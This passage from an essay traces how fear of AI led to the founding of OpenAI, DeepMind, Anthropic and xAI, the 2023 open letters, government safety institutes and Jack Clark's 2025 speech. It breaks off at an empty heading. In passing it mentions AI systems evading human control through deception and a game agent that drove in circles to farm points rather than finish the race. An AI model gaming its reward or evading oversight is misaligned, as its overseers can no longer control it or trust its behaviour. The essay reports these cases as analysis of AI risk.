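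Ng's comparison and Hawking's aliens differ on whether people can wait to prepare. Mars would take generations to become overcrowded, and people would see it happening, so they could safely wait. Waiting is dangerous when something will arrive at an unknown date and preparing for it may take decades. Hawking was closer to the truth on this. Ng argued that human-level AI needed very different methods, citing translation systems that had trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people. That example no longer holds for large language models, which learn from still more text, and "hundreds of years" now looks like a bad guess.

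But Ng also said that he didn't know how to work productively on the problem, and that objection applies to the percentage point in the calculation. Research that can't change the odds achieves nothing, however large the stakes, and in 2015 researchers couldn't know what kind of system they would have to make safe. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was too early to say with confidence which lines of research would matter. It also noted that deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the projects that won the first grants.

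## Companies founded because their founders feared AI

Alarm about AI may have encouraged investment in it. Elon Musk was backing OpenAI, a new laboratory that meant to build AI, within a year of his $10 million gift for safety research. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, nearly four times what he gave the safety researchers. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic, now one of its main rivals. The founders of both companies thought powerful AI might be catastrophic and gave that danger as a reason to build it.

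### DeepMind's early backers

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was the first of these companies. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at most kinds of work. One of its three founders, Shane Legg, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century. The founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky is a writer who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, who later paid for the Puerto Rico conference.

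Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind find funding. He probably meant this as a jab, since Yudkowsky wants the work stopped. But few investors in 2010 took AGI seriously, and those who did had often heard about it from people who feared it. Legg could have worried about AI and still wanted to build it out of scientific ambition, so fear was not necessarily the reason DeepMind was founded.

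### The emails of 2015

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk did not trust Google with it. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit mission. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him tracing OpenAI's founding to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page thought this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting.

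Musk gave that account in a lawsuit he wanted to win. The emails made public in the case are better evidence, because their writers weren't addressing a jury. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

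In his email, Altman gave no grounds for thinking that nobody could stop AI, and he didn't address whether a second project would make Google hurry. He and Musk may have discussed both points in person. In June Altman sent a fuller plan, with a governing group of five and safety as a "first-class requirement". He had also been preparing a public letter about regulation, but he proposed holding it back until the laboratory was running, when he expected more people to support it. Musk answered, "Agree on all", so the two men, who both considered AI dangerous, chose to start building it before asking for regulation.

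That autumn, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The draft founding announcement described a nonprofit that would advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no duty to earn a return, and would spread the technology widely so that power didn't concentrate. In an email that OpenAI later published and used against him, Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook.

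Fear of DeepMind led directly to higher pay and tighter deadlines at OpenAI. On the day of the launch, Altman had heard that DeepMind would make OpenAI's recruits huge counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman wrote later that the founding team got an extra $100,000 each the next day. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to go higher still. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that "If they win, it will be really bad news". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months to get the attention of the best researchers.

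OpenAI's promise of openness soon weakened. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that publishing everything might make AI more dangerous, because a careless group could use the research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it attracted recruits, but that as AGI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk agreed.

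### Distrust inside OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were reasoning about one another much as they had about Google. They wanted more money than donations could supply, so they discussed forming a for-profit company, and Musk asked for initial control of it. In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said that they shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one, and that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

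Musk left the board in February 2018. Altman gave a similar account of the dispute in court, testifying that the founders didn't want any one person to control AGI "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that despite the risks he described, Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). Musk had argued on the stand that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

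The jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. As Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury never ruled on the merits of his complaint. The verdict therefore did not establish who had kept the founding promises.

In the same autumn as the fight over control, OpenAI's leaders heard a proposal for avoiding a race. That July, Dario Amodei, a researcher who worked mainly on safety, had said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and hoped that they could cooperate instead. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an ethics and policy adviser. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's April 2026 account of Hedley's presentation. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories,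 which would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima adds that the presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China came close to treason, and he considered resigning.

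Much of this story comes from people who took sides in a long quarrel, and Brockman might well tell it differently. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI passed over a plan for cooperation when it had about 60 employees and only a few laboratories mattered. Nobody can know whether Google would have joined. OpenAI did keep a small part of the idea. In a 2019 draft announcement, it cited its charter in saying that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if investors got nothing, though this left OpenAI to decide which organisations qualified.

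### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Fortune reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much over safety. To Vima also describes years of fighting over credit and authority, and Amodei told Altman that he could not work with Brockman. Some of them might therefore have left without any fear of AI. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that serve the market with companies that serve the public good, and put the ideal mix at 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

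Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about frontier AI would build it. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers limited to small ones would learn too little. The company admitted that building frontier AI might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. At first it made a real sacrifice to prevent that, keeping the first version of its model Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. According to Singh's *Anthropic*, a profile in the Indian magazine Open, the founders were afraid of starting a race, but their former employer, OpenAI, started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November.

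In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who spent nearly two years at Anthropic, describes how the company became less cautious about advancing the frontier. Anthropic began unsure whether it should do research on AI capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh thinks the founders were sincere and that their sincerity is part of the problem. Employees who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

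Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus of October 2026 to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it won't slow down on its own. The next month, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement by scientists, lawyers and others who accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic is losing allies who helped make the company.

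### How fear turns into a race

Many people who fear AI never start a company. Yudkowsky, for example, fears it more than Altman does and wants everyone to stop building it. Founders who start a laboratory out of fear must also believe that someone will build the technology regardless, that they would handle it better than others would, and that getting there first matters a great deal.

With made-up numbers, a founder's reasoning might go like this. If a rival builds AGI alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If the founder's company builds it first, the chance is 10 per cent. With even odds of winning, entering lowers the overall risk to 15 per cent, and staying out starts to look irresponsible. But a second competitor makes both of them hurry. If haste adds more than five percentage points, entering has made the world less safe. In general, entering helps only if

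q(r − s) > h

where q is the newcomer's chance of getting there first, r is the risk if the rival wins, s is the risk if the newcomer wins, and h is the extra risk from haste.

The inequality assumes that the rival is certain to succeed. If the rival has only a 70 per cent chance of ever building AGI, staying out leaves a risk of 0.7 × 20 = 14 per cent. If entering makes AGI certain, the risk is 15 per cent, before counting any added risk from hurrying. Altman gave only one line to his "almost definitely not", although the argument depends heavily on it.

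Founders are also poor judges of r − s, the amount by which they are safer than the competition. Musk trusted himself more than Page or Hassabis, Brockman and Sutskever didn't trust Musk with sole control, and Amodei lost trust in Altman. They can't all have been the safest choice. If many people consider starting a laboratory, the ones who go ahead will tend to be those who overrate their own carefulness. The difference in safety can also shrink once they are competing, because a careful company that has to keep up with a careless one ends up working on the careless company's schedule.

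The advantage of being first makes all of this worse. Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author, testified for Musk that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he also thought the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. Each founder who joins the race also becomes a rival whom someone else distrusts. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to counter Google, and distrust of OpenAI's leaders then helped produce Anthropic and xAI.

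A very strong fear of AI gives people less reason to race. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who builds it, so r and s are nearly equal and entering the race achieves almost nothing. People have the most reason to enter if they think AI can be controlled but distrust whoever would control it. Much of the fear in the OpenAI emails is of this kind. Musk and his colleagues wrote much more about Google, Hassabis and dictatorship than about how to make a superintelligent machine safe.

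### Whether others would have built it anyway

The founders' defence is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded laboratories are at the frontier, and that their presence there will pull competitors into a "race to the top" on safety. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* sets out Anthropic's version of this argument. The first claim is plausible. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and the computing power used for the largest models was already growing about tenfold a year. Somebody else would probably have tried making language models much bigger.

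It is less clear when they would have done it. Anthropic credits several of its founders with the 2019 work on scaling laws, which showed that AI improves predictably as models get larger and train on more data. The same team, then at OpenAI, led the effort to train GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model. Google researchers had invented the underlying design, the transformer, and Google had a capable chatbot, but it didn't open one to the general public until after ChatGPT. So people who were worried about AI worked out much of the method, and a company founded by worried people showed how popular the result could be. Meta and several Chinese companies, which were not founded out of fear of AI, have since built strong models, but they had OpenAI's example to follow.

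Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 comes close to a test of the first claim. OpenAI released its own chatbot within months, so one company's restraint evidently delayed public access to chatbots very little. But OpenAI was also founded by people who feared AI, so the episode doesn't show how long the public would have waited if Google and Facebook had been the only companies in the field. Nobody can estimate that to the month, but a delay of a year or more seems quite possible.

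These companies have produced a great deal of safety research, and others have adopted some of their practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to build models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months. This is good evidence that a careful company can influence at least the written policies of its competitors.

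It is harder to count the companies' safety research as a benefit of founding them. Amodei was still at Google when he co-wrote the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so some of this work would have happened without the new companies. Safety research can also speed up the race to build AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. This method makes models better behaved, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that people in the field argue about whether it was "really" safety research, and thinks it was.

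Google's internal records from 2015 to 2022 could settle much of the dispute. If Google raised its budgets or brought forward its releases because of OpenAI, then fear of AI sped up Google's work. The founders' defence becomes much stronger if Google was about to release a chatbot anyway. Researchers could also check whether safety methods from OpenAI and Anthropic reduced failures in other companies' models, and whether those companies were developing their own alternatives.

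The founders' claim to be more careful than their rivals is easier to test, because a more careful company should sometimes give up a lead. Anthropic gave one up in 2022. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it later became to justify any decision that might make the company fall behind. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), by September 2026 AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own, and were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. Amodei now wants the companies to slow down together, which is close to what Hedley proposed in 2017, when there were far fewer companies to persuade.

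## The 2023 open letters and the government action that followed

Page Hedley's idea that AI laboratories should slow down together never went beyond internal discussions at OpenAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild open letter of 2015, publicly made a similar request to all the laboratories.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

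They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would start work on measures including new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. AI research in general could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

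The letter's language was much more frightening than in 2015. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" and asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also cited OpenAI's own recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew. The signatories agreed and said that point had arrived.

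Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories when the letter became news on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810.

No leading company announced a pause, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI in July. Anthropic and Meta released new models that month, but these were weaker than GPT-4, so they were within the letter's limit. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, but he also said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI may therefore have stayed within the limit for much of the six months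 without meaning to honour it. The closest thing to shared protocols was a set of voluntary promises that seven companies made to the White House in July, including outside testing of their models before release.

Insisting that all the key companies join was sensible, but it also let each company wait for the others. Six months was much too short for the stated purpose. More than three years later, nobody can show that a frontier model is safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so the pause would have either ended before achieving its purpose or had to continue for years.

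### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word warning. The signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

About 350 people had signed when it came out, according to ABC7 News' *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, several professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

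Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had not signed the pause letter, which would have restricted their own work. They could probably sign this one because it did not commit them to anything specific. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called for guardrails and institutions in the press release, but the sentence they signed contains no demand. As a fear appeal, it describes an enormous threat but offers no efficacy, because it does not tell readers what anyone could do.

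The Center for AI Safety deliberately left demands out of its *Statement on AI Risk*. It explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. A belief becomes common knowledge only when the people who hold it also know that others hold it. In early 2023, an official who worried about extinction risked looking eccentric by mentioning it, but from June the same official could quote the heads of three leading laboratories.

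People who warned about AI risked looking eccentric. At a White House briefing at the end of March, a Fox News reporter read out a researcher's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and several others in the room chuckled, according to The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. When the reporter asked about the pause letter, Jean-Pierre didn't say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. By the autumn, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister were quoting the extinction statement in major speeches.

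### Officials who cited the warnings

Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), all working on the EU's AI Act, published a joint response to the pause letter on 17 April. They disagreed with some of its "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed significant political attention. The draft Act regulated AI according to how risky each use was, which suited general-purpose models badly because people can use them for almost anything. The members promised to add rules for such models and asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to convene a global summit. According to Fox News, Dragoş Tudorache, one of the Act's lead negotiators, found the call for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but still a useful signal.

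The final Act, which became law in 2024, included the rules. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. This is the best-documented link between either warning and a binding rule. But the twelve members wrote that the arrival of powerful AI and the public's access to it had prompted them to reconsider, and mentioned the letter only afterward. EU governments had also discussed general-purpose AI in 2022. The technology itself was already a reason for new rules, and the letter probably strengthened the case for them.

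Officials quoted the extinction statement more widely. In June UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, said the loudest alarm was coming from the developers who had designed the technology, and added, "We must take those warnings seriously." In July Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI, and Guterres told members that AI's creators had warned of existential risks, according to The Business Standard's *UN chief warns of risks of artificial intelligence*. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the whole statement aloud in her annual address. She urged legislators to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and proposed a global expert panel on AI, like the one on climate change.

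The British government changed course more than any other government. On 29 March, while the pause letter was in the news, it published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators and paid little attention to catastrophic risks. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, at first largely to build British capability. In May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. On 7 June he announced a summit on AI safety.

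Sunak (2023) gave his reasons that autumn in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He quoted the extinction statement and said that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He also said that he didn't want to be alarmist, that some experts thought extinction would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. Then he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Jonas wanted fear to start an inquiry and then give way to other motives, and the speech comes fairly close to that.

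Here an official names a warning as his reason for acting. But the taskforce and the first official talk of existential threats came before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have started the change. Politicians also like to quote eminent people in support of decisions they have already made. Sunak's private meeting with three executives in May may well have mattered more. All three signed the statement six days later.

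### The executive order and Bletchley

The link between the warnings and the American executive order is much weaker. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes what had moved him, partly from interviews with his staff. He thought the government had acted too late on social media. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that a program could copy a person's voice from three seconds of recording. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and his deputy chief of staff said the film gave Biden "plenty more to worry about". The article mentions neither open letter, but it does report that labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with harms that AI was already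 causing.

The warnings may have reached Biden indirectly. On 4 May, between the two open letters, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of four AI companies to discuss the risks, and the White House (2023) recorded that Biden dropped by. The link rests on timing and acquaintances, and no document confirms it.

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security in its statement of purpose, but not extinction. However, its definition of the models it covers includes not only those that could help people make weapons or launch cyberattacks, but also those that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception, which is very close to what the letter-writers feared.

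Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Until officials set a better definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ by outside estimates, so the threshold was about five times higher than the line in the pause letter. Owners also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold in

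10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

The order included some items from the letter's list for governments, such as watermarks and the tracking of computing power, but it contained no pause, new regulator or liability rule. The letter may have influenced the order, or the same specialists may just have been advising everyone.

Two days after Biden signed his executive order, delegates from the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, met at Bletchley Park. Their agreement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems in controlling them and keeping them aligned with human intentions. It didn't use the word "extinction" or refer to either warning. The governments resolved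 to identify risks together, develop policies and meet again, but they qualified their statements five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

A smaller group, which did not include China, went a little further the next day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and the main Western AI companies recognised the importance of working together on testing. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and that Bengio, who had signed both warnings, would lead an international report on the science of AI risks.

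The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that mostly writes technical standards. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others founded institutes over the following year. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

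### The turn away from safety

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. Another order that month required officials to immediately review every policy and action that had resulted from Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. The organisers had already dropped "safety" from the meeting's name. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that when a very large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would mostly benefit the company. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

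Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as encoding alignment with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

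Within two years, the alarm of 2023 had faded from speeches and from the institutes' names, but the institutes continued much of the same work. They had always spent much of their time testing whether models could help people build weapons or break into computers, and that work suited their new names. The British institute also kept studying how people might lose control of AI, and in 2026 it was still testing models before their release.

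CAISI expanded its testing agreements under the administration that had renamed it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the government may test the companies' models before and after release, and that the companies may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running in a renegotiated form. CAISI therefore had agreements with five companies, up from two under Biden.

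The duty to report training runs ended, while the voluntary testing survived and expanded. The duty rested on an executive order, which the next president could cancel in a day, so its end doesn't show that voluntary arrangements last longer than binding ones. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are also binding, but a legislature passed them, and removing them would take another law.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

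While American policy was moving away from safety, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more than it had in 2023. On 22 October 2025 it published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

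The pause letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than one that already existed. The 2025 signatories did not ask for limits on existing models, but they set no end date and didn't say who would decide when scientists agreed or how much public support was enough. Russell, who signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it might cause extinction. That is a fair description of the condition about science, but the condition about public support goes further because it would let the public refuse superintelligence no matter how safe it was.

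The 2025 letter drew a wider range of signatories than the letters of 2023, when most of the prominent names came from science and technology. Hinton and Bengio signed it alongside Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 134,000, over four times the number on the pause letter.

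According to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a blog post that passes on a newsletter's summary, nobody from the leadership of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or Meta signed the 2025 statement, though one OpenAI employee did. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had agreed in 2023 that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but they did not sign this demand that development stop until scientists agree it is safe. Musk signed the pause letter but not the 2025 statement, and by then he had a frontier laboratory of his own to lose. Whether people sign a warning seems to depend a good deal on what they would have to give up, and it is easiest to get everyone to sign when nobody has to give up anything.

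The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed on the basis of the second figure that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His claim goes further than the answers show, because it counts everyone who didn't choose unregulated development as an opponent of the race.

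No government has adopted the prohibition, and the American administration of the time wanted companies to build faster.

### Whether institutions without limits were worth having

Two years after Bletchley, the institute behind the pause letter was unimpressed by what governments had done. In its announcement of the 2025 statement, Hardin wrote that companies were pursuing dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". This is an overstatement, since the EU's rules already applied and California had passed laws. But it fits most of what followed the 2023 warnings, because governments founded bodies that could examine a model but had no power to stop its release. On this view, the alarm did some harm, because politicians could use a summit and a new institute to appear to have dealt with a danger that was still growing.

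The details support much of this criticism. The Congressional Research Service says the 2024 testing agreements didn't provide for public transparency or cover every frontier company. It also warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the problems. Other critics made the distraction claim. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts responding to Sunak's speech said there was still too much focus on speculative catastrophe and too little on harms AI was already causing.

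Sunak had defended the lack of limits in advance, saying Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. That was reasonable in 2023, when hardly anyone in government knew how to test a frontier model. The argument gets weaker with each year of testing, unless the results eventually lead to rules. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed mandatory testing as something Congress might consider.

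Defenders of the institutes argue more convincingly that later governments could build on them. In the spring of 2026, when the Trump administration began to worry about what new models could do to computer security, it already had an agency with trained testers and working agreements with two leading companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's executive order of June 2026 resemble tasks in the order he had revoked.

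The influence of the open letters can be overstated. The June order put the National Security Agency, which the letters did nothing to create, in charge of designing a classified test for frontier models. An American government that wanted to examine AI models in 2026 would have found someone to do it even without the institutes. The institutes probably did save time, though. The American one signed its first agreements with companies almost ten months after it was announced. At that pace, a government starting from nothing in May 2026 would have signed its first agreements in early 2027, though a badly frightened one might have done so sooner.

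## The charge that AI warnings are fear-mongering or marketing

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit, without naming a company, that governments should ask whether safety rules would mostly benefit the companies requesting them. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, named Anthropic as one such company in response to a speech by Jack Clark, one of its founders. Many people share Sacks's suspicion that those who warn about AI are using fear to hold back competitors or sell a product.

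### Clark's speech

Clark gave the speech, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter as *Import AI 431* (2025). He began by recalling that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, then turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. He said that with AI, people turn on the light and find a real creature.

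Clark meant that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and can't fully explain or predict the result. He did not mean that AI is conscious, and he wrote afterwards that his argument would be the same either way. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed more signs of "situational awareness" than earlier models and sometimes behaved as though it knew what it was.

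Clark gave two main reasons for being "deeply afraid". One was that AI systems pursue goals that differ from what their developers intended. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an AI agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. Its reward depended on the score, so instead of finishing the race it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, to hit the same high-scoring target repeatedly. Clark thinks a language model trained to be helpful has the same problem, because developers can only reward a rough substitute for helpfulness. His other reason was that AI had begun to write useful parts of the software for building its successors. He said this was not yet self-improving AI, but he could see a path to it.

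Clark thought denial was the greater danger because people can't tame something they refuse to believe in. "You are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real", he told the audience. His argument is close to Hans Jonas's rule of giving the bad forecast more weight, and it has the same weakness, which is that false alarms can also do harm. A child who mistakes clothes for a creature loses some sleep, but a government that overestimates the danger of AI may block useful technology for years. Clark didn't discuss that risk. Before Sacks questioned Clark's motives, Clark had questioned those of his opponents, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was only a tool.

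He ended by proposing that AI companies spend less time persuading people of their own theories of disaster and more time asking people what worries them. The public should then compel the companies to release the relevant data. He gave several examples, saying "Force us" each time. People anxious about jobs should demand economic data, those anxious about children's safety or mental health should make companies monitor for harm and share what they find, and those anxious about misaligned AI should make companies publish details about it.

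As a fear appeal, the speech offers far more efficacy than the 2023 extinction statement, because Clark told listeners what they could ask for. But he also predicted that there would "surely be some crisis", and said a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures. Someone who already distrusted Anthropic could easily read that as a lobbying plan.

### Sacks's accusation

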